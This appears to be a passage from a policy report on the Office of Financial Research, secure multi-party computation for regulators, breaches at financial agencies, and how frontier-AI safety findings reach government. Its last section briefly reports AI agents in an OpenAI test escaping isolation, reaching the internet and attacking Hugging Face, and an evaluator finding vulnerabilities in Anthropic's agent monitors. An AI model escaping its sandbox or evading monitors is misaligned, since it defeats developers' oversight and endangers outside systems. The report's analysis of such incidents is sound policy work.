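Feldberg, a former OFR official, gives a more specific reason to keep the office in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*. Investment funds now lend directly to businesses in a market of about $2 trillion that is growing by about 20 percent a year, and FSOC, the Federal Reserve and the OFR all reported that they lacked the data to understand it fully. Feldberg also credits OFR researchers with warning about hedge funds' borrowing to trade Treasury securities before the Treasury market came under stress in March 2020. The warnings did not prevent the stress, and Congressional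 Research Service analysts see a similar pattern at FSOC. The council's 2022 annual report discussed the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, but regulators took no public action before three large banks failed the following spring.

### What happens to the data

When an office closes, its confidential records, its legal power to collect more, and any agreements that only it has signed do not automatically pass to the same successor. Stacey Schreft, a deputy director of the OFR until March 2025, told Notes on the Crises that no other organization had the authority to collect the OFR's repo data from across the market. Another agency would need that authority before it could take over, and the transfer could interrupt collection for a long time.

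The agreements would be just as hard to transfer. Under the Federal Reserve's terms, only OFR researchers and FSOC staff who needed the stress-test files could see them. Another Treasury office that inherited the files would not be an outside recipient, but its staff would not be authorized to see them. The two sides would probably have to negotiate again, and the last negotiation took almost three years.

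A successor would also need suitable computers and people who understood the records. Schreft said that more than 80 firms sent data to the OFR through automated connections, and that the Treasury's other systems could not process the data. Schreft, a former manager of the office, had reason to stress how hard it would be to replace, but an agency could not easily improvise daily checks on trillions of dollars of loans.

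Moving the records to a regulator might solve the technical problem but create another. Firms and agencies were more willing to give the OFR data because it does not supervise anyone. A hedge fund that reported its loans to a research office might object if the SEC's enforcement lawyers later received the same records. The SEC already sees some of that information on Form PF, but the fund could fairly complain that the government had changed the purpose of the data after collecting it.

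Deleting the files is not a solution, because federal agencies generally need approval from the National Archives to destroy records, and because analysts need the old data to recognize an unusual day in the market.

The 2025 House provision would have cut the OFR's budget to zero but left the law in place. Companies would still have had to send the office their repo records every business day. The office would still have had a legal duty to protect all the data it held, but no staff to do so.

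Shrinking the OFR raises some of the same problems that closing it would have. Agencies that receive the OFR's data only have to match its security, so if cuts weakened that security, they would also lower the standard for those agencies.

The departures also carry a risk, because staff take what they know with them. Former staff are still barred from working for financial companies for one year, but employees who accepted the March 2026 offer could stay on paid leave through September. Someone who lost access that March would have had only about six months of the bar left when the leave ended.

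Meanwhile, Congress has given the OFR more work. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar), requires the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to report to the OFR each year on the risks stablecoins pose. Feldberg points out that those reports must include any confidential data and assessments. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a bill to set minimum budgets and staffing for the OFR and FSOC, but the Treasury went ahead with the layoff notices two months later.

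## Computing joint totals without exchanging the underlying records

People outside the agency that collected the records could read them, whether the OFR sent copies of its data to other agencies or let their analysts log in to JADE, its shared workspace. If agencies need only a joint figure, such as the total that a hedge fund owes to the firms they supervise, they can calculate it without showing each other any records, using a cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation.

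For simple totals, the method takes little computation and the mathematics is well established. It protects the data that goes into the calculation, but not what people can infer from the result. A total also does not show which firm is in trouble. There is no public sign that FSOC's members have used the method to combine their data.

### Three agencies and one total

Suppose the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC each know how much the firms they supervise have lent to the same hedge fund. The amounts are $40 million, $25 million and $35 million, and no agency wants to reveal its own.

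The three agencies agree to work modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. Each agency splits its figure into three numbers, called shares. The Federal Reserve, whose figure is 40, picks two shares at random, 612 and 207, and sets the third at 221 so that the three add up to 1,040, which ends in 040. It keeps the first share and privately sends the second to the SEC and the third to the CFTC. The other two agencies do the same with their figures.

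| Figure | Share held by the Federal Reserve | Share held by the SEC | Share held by the CFTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve: 40 | 612 | 207 | 221 |
| SEC: 25 | 318 | 954 | 753 |
| CFTC: 35 | 489 | 76 | 470 |
| Sum of the column | 1,419 | 1,237 | 1,444 |
| Published (last three digits) | 419 | 237 | 444 |

Each agency adds up the shares in its column and publishes the last three digits of the total. The published numbers add up to 1,100, which ends in 100, so the fund owes $100 million.

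The SEC has seen 207, one share of the Federal Reserve's figure. It learns nothing about the figure from this share, because for every possible figure from 0 to 999 there are other shares that would fit, all equally likely. The published sums don't help either, since each includes random shares that the SEC hasn't seen. It can only subtract its own 25 from the total and conclude that the other two agencies have 75 between them.

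The agencies have to choose a modulus larger than any possible total, or a debt of $1,100 million would also come out as 100. They also have to measure the same thing. If two of them count the same loan, the total will be too high, and nobody will be able to look through the records to find the duplicate.

### The proposal by Abbe, Khandani and Lo

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed using this kind of arithmetic to monitor the financial system. Financial firms would calculate industry-wide risks together and publish the results, without a regulator collecting the data. Lo was then a consultant to the OFR and the chief strategist of an investment firm.

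Firms can compute the total of their secret figures without revealing them if each pair of firms first exchanges random numbers. Each firm adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result. Every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel in the total. In one example that uses arithmetic modulo 3, firms with secret figures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 publish 1, 1.1 and 1.5. These add up to 3.6, which is 0.6 modulo 3, the sum of the secret figures.

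This provably reveals nothing about the individual figures beyond their sum. The proof assumes that every figure lies within a known range and that the firms follow the instructions and do not collude, though they may study whatever they receive. Cryptographers call such participants "honest but curious".

Sums are enough to calculate averages and variances. The method can also measure correlations, such as whether two firms' borrowing tends to rise at the same time, by using a second kind of protocol that multiplies the two firms' figures together. A sum needs only two rounds of messages, and the method's designers expected the calculation to run very quickly even with several thousand participants.

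They illustrated the method with the real estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, quarter by quarter from June 1986 to December 2010. They did all the calculations themselves from figures the Federal Reserve had already made public, so this was a demonstration rather than a trial. The numbers the banks would have published look like noise but add up to the correct total in every quarter.

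The method can also produce a Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding the squares of the participants' market shares. For exposures of 40, 25 and 35, the index is 0.345, close to the minimum of 0.333 for three participants. Abbe and his coauthors would calculate it from two secure sums, the total of the exposures and the total of their squares.

With so few participants, that reveals a lot. The SEC would learn that the figures add up to 100 and their squares to 3,450. After subtracting its own 25 and the square of 25, it would know that the other two figures add up to 75 and their squares to 2,825. Only 40 and 35 fit, so the SEC would know both figures but not which agency each belonged to. A larger group, or a protocol that published only the index, would reveal less.

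### What people can work out from the answers

Two years later, the OFR working paper *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013) took up this problem. It compares secure computation to an incorruptible go-between who collects everyone's figures, does the agreed calculation and announces only the result. People can still draw conclusions from that result, even if the go-between is perfect.

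Subtraction is the simplest way to do so. Suppose the three agencies publish their $100 million total in March. In April the CFTC drops out, nothing else changes, and the new total is $65 million. Anyone who has seen both totals can subtract one from the other to get the CFTC's figure, $35 million. As Flood and his coauthors point out, a university that publishes its departments' average salaries every month can reveal a new professor's pay in the same way.

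Even if the main total leaves nobody out, publishing totals for smaller groups can reveal individual figures. Totals of 65, 75 and 60 for the three possible pairs are enough to recover all three figures. In general, recovering a set of secret figures takes only about as many different totals as there are figures. An agency could refuse to answer questions that would reveal too much, but if it looks at the data before deciding, its refusals can also reveal information.

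Collusion makes this worse. If the SEC and the CFTC share their figures with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 100 to get the Federal Reserve's 40, and no protocol can stop them. In a group of ten, four colluders would learn only the combined figure of the other six.

Protocols for more complicated calculations can have weaknesses of their own. Abbe and his coauthors designed one for correlations in which a third party with no data helps two firms with the arithmetic. The protocol splits each of the first firm's numbers into three shares. The second firm receives two and the helper receives the third, so they can reconstruct the first firm's entire record if they collude.

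By 2013 Flood and colleagues considered the 2011 protocol out of date in speed and security. Newer protocols could protect honest participants no matter how many others colluded, but a cheater could still quit after seeing the answer and leave everyone else without it. This risk seems tolerable among government agencies, which would at least know who had quit.

### False and mistaken figures

If the CFTC entered 350 instead of 35, whether by mistake or deliberately, the protocol would accept the figure and produce a total of 415, and no other agency could tell which figure was wrong.

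Abbe and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the usual remedies, inspections and penalties. They also argued that firms would have little reason to lie because their figures would stay private. That is reasonable for a firm that only wants to protect its trading strategy, but a firm with a dangerous position might still want the industry's total to look reassuring.

When agencies combine their data, mistakes like those in the banks' stress-test files are a bigger concern than lies. Agencies that see only the total cannot spot a strange figure in another agency's data and ask about it.

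### Who owes whom

A total of $100 million could mean that one fund owes everything or that ten funds owe $10 million each. The first case is usually more dangerous, because a single failure could cause all the losses. A Herfindahl index would distinguish the two cases but would not identify the fund.

If dealers had jointly calculated a concentration index for credit default swaps in 2007, it might have shown that a few firms had sold much of the protection. Officials would still have had to find out that AIG was one of them, and who would lose money if it could not pay.

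Flood and his coauthors therefore suggest using joint figures as an alarm. In one of their proposals, supervisors in several countries would together calculate a monthly index of how concentrated cross-border repo lending was. If the index rose sharply, each supervisor would examine the firms in its own country, using its existing access to their books. This is probably the best use of the method, although the supervisors would still need an ordinary agreement to share what they found.

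A secret sum would have been less useful to the state regulator and OTS when they met in November 2007. With only two parties, each can find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. A different protocol could have told them only whether the cash that AIG might need exceeded what its parent company had, but someone would first have had to think of that question.

OTS's doubts about Financial Products' valuations were not numbers that anyone could add up, either. Secure computation needs an exact procedure, while supervisors often rely on judgment and do not know what they are looking for until they see it. (A summary of an AI finding can lose the same kind of judgment.)

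### Masking, aggregation and noise

Agencies have simpler ways to make confidential data safe to release, but unlike secure computation, most require one trusted office to see all the records first.

The Office of Financial Research already publishes totals from Form PF in its *Hedge Fund Monitor*. It adds up the reports of hedge funds with at least $500 million in net assets, rounds the results and leaves blank any figure that might expose a particular filer. The SEC's *Private Funds Statistics* (2022) does much the same.

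Each step loses something:

- **Aggregation** hides who holds what, and is open to the subtraction described above.
- **Rounding** introduces errors. Rounded to the nearest ten, 40, 25 and 35 become 40, 30 and 40, which add up to 110.
- **Masking** leaves gaps where only a few firms are active, and one of those firms may be the one that regulators should worry about. It can also fail. If a table shows 40, a blank, 35 and a total of 100, the blank is obviously 25, so the publisher has to remove another number as well.

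Another option is to add statistical noise, a random amount that blurs the published figure. The strictest version, differential privacy, limits how much including or removing one participant's data can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon, where epsilon is a chosen parameter. An epsilon of 0.1 allows a change of about 10 percent.

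This works well for large groups of people. If a million mortgages average $300,000 and none exceeds $1 million, the standard method would add an average error of $10 million to a total of $300 billion, which hardly matters. But if three agencies each have up to $50 million of exposure to a fund, and their true total is $100 million, the same protection requires an average error of $500 million.

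Flood and his coauthors recognized that some financial firms are too large to have a "crowd" to hide in. They suggested hiding only changes up to a certain size. If the agencies set that limit at $1 million, the average error would fall to $10 million, and the published total might be $92 million or $109 million. Errors of that size would conceal a small trade but not the Federal Reserve's $40 million.

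The protection also weakens with each release. Twelve monthly releases, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a combined epsilon of 1.2, so one participant's data could make some sets of results more than three times as likely. An agency that publishes a figure every month must add more noise or accept less privacy.

Noise and secure computation solve different problems, so agencies could combine them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland built two indexes of financial stress, one from public data and one that also used confidential data. The second would have been significantly more accurate at the height of the crisis, but the bank could not publish it. Flood and his coauthors proposed releasing a version with enough noise to protect the firms, but left open whether it would still be accurate enough.

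### Official use in 2025 and 2026

Danish farmers used secure computation in 2008 to set prices for sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids, and a system in Estonia has used it to compile business statistics. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes how banks could use it to estimate their joint losses in bad markets without revealing their portfolios.

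Financial authorities have mostly just experimented with these methods. Banque de France (2023) reported on a 2022 event at which companies presented twelve prototypes that used secure computation and related methods to detect money laundering. According to Kiffmeister (2026), in *Kiffmeister’s #Fintech Daily Digest (20261013)*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published an update in October 2026 on a prototype that protects the privacy of people who pay with digital cash. This prototype tests payments rather than the use of supervisory data.

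The provisional agenda of the Banco de Portugal and Irving Fisher Committee's *Workshop on data security and privacy* (2026), held in Lisbon in September, comes closer. It lists a BIS talk on using such methods to open up detailed supervisory information, and one by Malaysia's central bank on producing shared indicators of digital assets through confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware. None of the named speakers is from a US agency.

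The most developed official project comes from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which commissioned a system that many organizations could reuse for joint calculations. According to its contractor, Cybernetica, two years of work, ending in March 2026, produced a detailed design, a legal analysis and a small prototype. Nobody has yet built the full system. *JOCONDE MPCaaS* (Talviste, 2025), a presentation by a Cybernetica manager, explains that a shared system might help because the technology is hard to deploy, needs specialized skills, and is wasteful to rebuild for every pilot.

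OpenMined's *Eliminating Silos Without Sacrificing Privacy* reports that a US federal advisory committee recommended tools for analyzing government data in place. The committee was advising on a planned national data service for researchers, not on FSOC.

FSOC's members use masking and aggregation, but they have not announced any use of secure computation to combine their confidential records. In the known arrangements, members still transfer the data itself. For example, the SEC told Congress that it gives Form PF data to the Federal Reserve Board as well as to FSOC. An agency could be running an unannounced pilot, but there is no evidence of one.

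Regulators have some good reasons not to use methods that compute joint totals without exchanging records. An agency that holds all the relevant records, as the Federal Reserve did with the stress-test files, can calculate a total itself and send that. The OFR could not have evaluated the tests from a total anyway. Section 112(d) also already lets member agencies give FSOC their records, so they have less need for a method that avoids sharing them.

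State and foreign regulators have more to gain because that permission does not cover them. A state insurance department could contribute a figure to a joint total without giving anyone its files. Its lawyers would still have to decide whether sending out random shares counts as disclosure, and whether the department may reveal the total.

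## Security breaches at the agencies that hold financial data

FSOC's members still send each other actual records, so the safety of a record depends on every agency that has a copy. Since 2015, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the SEC, the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) have all had serious breaches. As far as is publicly known, all four lost information they held for their own work, not records another agency had shared through FSOC. But under the 2011 MOU each agency protects shared records with its own safeguards, so the breaches are good evidence of how safe shared records would be.

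### An early warning about the OFR

Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a computer security training organization, warned about the OFR's data security when the office was new. According to A-Team Insight's *OFR’s Ref Data Could be a Cyber Attack Target*, he thought government security was so lax that any data the office gathered would be "easy prey" for criminals and hostile states. He was especially worried about small agencies, which might be unable to afford first-class defenses. He argued that moving data from well-protected financial companies to weaker government or contractor computers would put it at risk.

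Paller wanted the office to check its main controls every day, require multifactor authentication for all users, test its software for flaws, and keep a team of at least eight people searching its logs for intruders. Auditors would verify these defenses and face consequences if they missed well-known problems. The OFR had seven employees in the spring of 2011, so the log team alone would have more than doubled its staff.

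### Departing employees at the FDIC

Paller was mainly worried about outsiders, but the FDIC's losses came from its own staff. In late 2015 and early 2016, eight employees took sensitive files shortly before leaving, according to the agency's Office of Inspector General in *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents* (2018).

The most alarming case involved living wills, which are plans for winding down large banks and generally describe their critical operations, suppliers and data centers. In September 2015, an employee in New York abruptly resigned and took parts of three plans on a portable drive and a printed summary of a fourth. Investigators recovered the material, and the employee was indicted in March 2018 for theft of government property.

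FDIC OIG's *The FDIC’s Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (2016) found that the FDIC had reasons to worry about this employee beforehand, including major financial problems and several disputes with managers. Before leaving, she had signed a form stating that she had returned all confidential information.

The other seven incidents exposed personal information about 121,633 people, including Social Security numbers. Some of the files also contained bank examination reports and suspicious activity reports, in which banks tell the government about possible crimes.

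In every case, the FDIC's monitoring software flagged the copying on or before the employee's last day. But staff discovered each incident only after the employee had left, 10 to 68 days after the first alert. FDIC OIG found that the agency lacked the procedures and resources to review the alerts promptly. Before September 2015, the software monitored only shared network folders, email and web traffic, so employees could have copied files to portable drives without triggering an alert.

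The FDIC was also slow to notify Congress and the affected bank customers. On December 2, 2015, it established that a former employee in Florida had taken more than 10,000 Social Security numbers, which required it to inform Congress within seven days. It did so on February 26, 2016, a week after the inspector general pointed out the mistake, and began notifying customers in November 2016. The former employee had denied owning a portable drive, and her lawyer handed it over more than 11 weeks after the first download. The FDIC never determined whether anyone had copied the data in the meantime.

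The FDIC's chief information officer told a House committee that all the incidents except the one in New York were accidental, American Banker reported. But one employee explained that he took files in case he came back to work at the agency, which is hard to reconcile with an accident. He also returned the wrong drive and falsely said there was no other drive.

After the New York incident, the FDIC phased out portable drives and added printing controls in the area where the employee had worked. It accepted all 13 of the inspector general's 2018 recommendations and had completed two when the report came out.

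### Unpublished company news at the SEC

In 2016 an intruder broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for collecting companies' public disclosures, through a software flaw in the part that handles test filings. Companies use test filings to check that the system will accept a document, and some contained information that was not yet public.

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and patched the flaw promptly, according to FTF News. But it learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That was at least seven months after it detected the intrusion. Hedge funds feared this kind of breach when they asked for confidential reporting.

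The SEC disclosed the breach in September 2017. Piwowar (2017), one of the commissioners who ran the agency, wrote in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he had only recently learned of it. If a commissioner did not know about the breach, another agency could hardly have considered it when deciding whether to send the SEC confidential records.

SEC chairman Jay Clayton said he believed the intrusion had not exposed personal information or endangered the financial system, according to ExecutiveGov. He had started a wider security review in May 2017, before learning of the possible trading. The SEC set up a senior working group on cybersecurity and planned exercises to practice responding to an incident, The Hedge Fund Journal reported.

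### A stolen key at the Treasury

In 2024 hackers broke into Treasury computers through BeyondTrust, a software company whose cloud service let technicians repair the department's computers remotely. They used a stolen key to override the service's protections, enter employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury Department (2024) told senators that the evidence pointed to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state, but China denied the accusation.

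*Chinese hackers accessed thousands of Treasury files, including Yellen’s, officials told lawmakers* (2025) reports that officials told lawmakers in a briefing that the hackers had access from September 30 to November 18. They reached 419 computers and at least 3,029 files. They also obtained usernames and passwords, sensitive law enforcement data and material on national security reviews of foreign investments, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025).

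The Treasury learned of the breach on December 8, when BeyondTrust called. The hackers had gotten in 69 days earlier and had finished 20 days before the call. The Treasury took the compromised service offline, alerted the government's cybersecurity agency immediately, and alerted Congress on December 30.

The Treasury has since reported progress on encrypting stored data and on phishing-resistant logins, according to its inspector general's section of CIGFO's 2026 annual report. Both are sensible, but better employee logins might not have stopped this attack, because the hackers used the vendor's key. The strict identity checks that Paller insisted on for every user would have had the same limitation.

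### Twenty-one months inside the OCC's email

An intruder had access to email at the OCC, which supervises national banks, from May 2023 until February 2025. The intruder reached more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, Banking Dive reported, citing Bloomberg's account of a draft letter to Congress. The intruder got in through a service account with administrator privileges. Service accounts are normally used by software rather than people.

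On February 11, 2025, Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, warned the OCC about unusual activity. The next day, the agency confirmed the breach and shut down the account. The OCC (2025) told Congress that some of the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work. Even an agency that protects its databases well can lose their contents if staff discuss them by email.

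The OCC disclosed the incident on February 26 but gave almost no details, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident*. The agency classified the breach as a major incident on April 7, 54 days after confirming it, and informed Congress the next day. Some banks learned the extent of the breach only from Bloomberg's reporting.

Rodney Hood, the OCC's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised to correct them. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said it had reset every login credential in its Microsoft system, was tightening the system's settings and had increased oversight of the contractor that managed its email. It also hired outside experts to examine the separate systems that banks use to send it files.

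The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes the agency's security policies and controls as meeting or exceeding federal requirements. This is the agency's own assessment, and formal compliance would not necessarily have exposed the intruder sooner.

### Some banks stopped sending files

Within days of the OCC's notice to Congress, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sharing information with the agency electronically, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025). The Wall Street Journal's sources said Bank of America did the same.

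Citigroup, which was under a consent order (a formal agreement to fix problems the OCC had found), did not. The order may have left it less free to resist. Another source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had not usually emailed classified information anyway.

The pause is unusually direct evidence that a regulator can lose the cooperation of the firms it supervises after a breach. Earlier arguments that leaks make banks less forthcoming had relied mostly on reasoning about incentives. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' decision a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them.

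That probably overstates it. Examiners working inside the banks could still see the information they needed, so the banks had changed how they delivered information more than what they were willing to reveal. The banks also had a practical reason for caution, because they regularly give the OCC reports on weaknesses in their computer defenses, which hackers could use to attack them.

Advisers told S&P Global that banks could use paper or flash drives instead, though these were less efficient. Flash drives would also have been a questionable remedy, given what had happened at the FDIC.

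In June 2025 the banks' trade associations warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about weak security at federal regulators, according to American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective'*. A breach at one regulator can therefore make firms warier of others, including those with better security.

### The OFR's own record

Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak of confidential data through FSOC or the OFR. The closest case is the Treasury hack. Unnamed US officials told the Washington Post that the hackers had compromised the OFR and the office that administers economic sanctions (*Treasury's sanctions office hacked by Chinese government, officials say*, carried by the Daily Herald). The Taipei Times (2025) also named the OFR, but its source was the Post, so it is not independent confirmation.

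The officials did not describe what the hackers took from the OFR. In its letter, the Treasury mentioned workstations and the documents their users kept, but not the databases where the OFR might store repo records or stress-test files. An analyst's computer could still hold extracts from those databases, notes about a particular firm or a password to another system. So there is a credible report that hackers got into the OFR, but no public evidence that they obtained its most sensitive data.

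No inspector general appears to have published a review devoted to the OFR's security. Of the 14 joint reports on CIGFO's 2026 list, only the 2012 audit is about FSOC's protection of non-public information. The Treasury's inspector general has examined the OFR on other subjects, as in *The Office of Financial Research's Hiring Practices Complied With Federal Requirements* (2020), and its current audit of the OFR concerns the recent staff cuts.

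Auditors may have tested the OFR's systems without publishing the results. Treasury OIG audited the cybersecurity of the Treasury's Departmental Offices, the headquarters organization that includes the OFR. It made five recommendations, two of which are still listed as open, but the public listing withholds their text as sensitive. Withholding it is reasonable because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker, but an agency deciding whether to trust the OFR would have to ask for the results privately.

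A leak of a bank's examination report that started a run, or a published file of hedge funds' positions, would have been hard to hide, so the lack of a confirmed leak means that probably neither has happened. Quiet theft is much harder to rule out. The OCC did not notice its intruder for 21 months, and a foreign government that stole repo records would have no reason to announce it. Even if a shared record surfaced, most members in 2012 had no log that would have helped trace it.

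A clean record over a short period is also weak evidence. An office with a 10 percent chance of a leak each year, which would be alarmingly high, would still have about a one-in-five chance of a clean 15-year record, even if every leak became public (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). FSOC's record is even weaker evidence, because members exchanged little sensitive data in the early years and the stress-test files did not reach the OFR until 2016 at the earliest.

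### How each added holder changes the risk

The risk from sharing depends on both the number of holders and how careful each one is. The earlier illustration, in which ten holders had about an 18 percent chance of at least one leak, assumed they were all equally careful. The table below also includes cases where some are more careful than others. Each result is one minus the product of the holders' chances of keeping the data safe. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real agencies.

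| Holders of the record | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| One at 2% | 2% |
| Ten at 2% | 18.3% |
| Nine at 1% and one at 10% | 17.8% |
| Ten at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 1% | 8.6% |

One careless agency can sharply raise the risk of a leak even when nine others are careful. In the third row, bringing the weak holder up to the standard of the rest would cut the risk from 17.8 to 9.6 percent, while removing one of the careful holders would cut it only to 17 percent. An agency worried about leaks should therefore care more about the security of the weakest recipient than about whether there are nine recipients or ten.

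It may not know which one that is. The agencies' controls already differed in 2012, and an agency's security can deteriorate. In 2025, the Federal Reserve's inspector general downgraded the Fed's security program from level 4 to level 3 and found it no longer effective, according to National Mortgage News' *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's program was also no longer effective.

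Counting each agency as one holder also leaves out the number of people inside it who can read a record. The Federal Reserve's examiners use a platform called OASIS to document their supervision of the largest banks. The inspector general reported in its section of CIGFO's 2026 report that OASIS users could see more confidential information than their assignments seemed to require. As the FDIC found, any one of those people can be the source of a leak, so limiting access within an agency may reduce the risk as much as sharing with fewer agencies.

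The table also leaves out the benefit of sharing. Adding a tenth careful agency to nine others raises the chance of a leak by about 0.9 percentage points, a small risk to accept if that agency supervises a firm about to fail.

### Why shared vendors change the arithmetic

Multiplying the chances together is correct only if a breach at one holder does not make a breach at another more likely. Agencies that use the same vendor do not meet that condition. The Stack reported that BeyondTrust had confirmed the attack affected 17 of its customers. In an earlier hack, spies who read email at the State and Commerce departments relied partly on a signing key that Microsoft had failed to secure.

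Suppose that each of ten agencies has a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach through its own mistakes, and that they all use a vendor with a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach that exposes every customer. Each agency's total risk is about 2 percent. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 18 percent, and the chance that all ten agencies lose data in the same year would be practically zero. Sharing the vendor lowers the first chance to about 10 percent and raises the second to about 1 percent.

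Whether that is an improvement depends on what data the agencies hold. If all ten have copies of the same file, a breach of all ten is hardly worse than a breach of one, so the shared vendor has made the file safer. If each has different records, an attacker who breaks into the vendor could combine a bank's loans from one agency with a hedge fund's borrowing from another and work out who owes what to whom.

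A large vendor may also be better at spotting intruders than its customers. Microsoft noticed the activity in the OCC's email when the OCC had not, and a small agency running its own mail system might have taken even longer. Using different vendors would reduce the chance that every agency is breached at once, but it could leave some of them with weaker protection.

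## How sensitive findings about frontier AI reach government agencies

The breaches at the SEC, the Treasury and the OCC exposed records about companies and people. An AI finding is a result of testing, inspecting or monitoring a frontier AI model or its developer. It can be more directly useful to an attacker than those records, because it may describe a working way to break into a bank. Several government offices receive AI findings or soon will, but no law covers these findings the way the Dodd-Frank Act covers financial data. Most of the rules come from voluntary agreements between AI companies and whoever tests their models, and few of those agreements are public.

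### What a leak would do

Some models are very good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organizations, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and Google, and some of these organizations began repairing weaknesses in their systems (CNBC, *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). A criminal who obtained a list of unrepaired flaws could use it immediately. The danger ends once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix, so telling the maker quickly reduces the risk.

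Evidence of a dangerous capability differs from a report of a software flaw because nobody can patch the capability. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). OpenAI disclosed the attack, and knowing that it happened does not help a criminal much. A full account of how to get a model to behave this way might help one, and would stay useful until defenses improved.

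A finding can also expose a weakness in a developer's safeguards. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic can fix these, which should make the information harmless fairly soon. But other developers may have built similar systems with the same weaknesses, and they can't fix those weaknesses if nobody tells them.

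Research methods are the hardest to protect, because once a competitor learns how a company speeds up model training, the company cannot undo the disclosure. A leak could also speed up AI development everywhere, which many people consider dangerous in itself. The developer's commercial interest and the public interest therefore both favor secrecy, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one motivated a decision to withhold information.

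### The assessment Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example of this last problem. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated speedup is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

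Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it didn't want confidential details to help its competitors develop AI faster.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact material, and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table works somewhat like FSOC's data inventory, since readers learn that a record exists without seeing it. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

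According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop AI research from speeding up further. An official deciding how urgently to prepare would probably want that analysis more than anything else in the assessment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a government expert who saw it might have disagreed with METR's reading.

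On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading a private version of the company's report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator choosing between the two judgments would have only the public version of Anthropic's report.

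Redactions had mattered less a few months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). The difference in subject may explain why redactions mattered less. The earlier report was about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, while the November assessment was about how Anthropic builds its models, which its competitors would want to know.

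### Evaluators inside the companies

This kind of access is becoming more permanent. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

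Anthropic compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but bank examiners give their full findings to a regulator, which can order the bank to act. The public sees almost none of those findings. METR publishes its findings without the sensitive parts, and no agency appears to have a right to see what is left out.

METR belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and a California cybersecurity task force, works with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Consortium membership does not release METR from its promises to AI companies. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing,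 and they refer to it by a codename.

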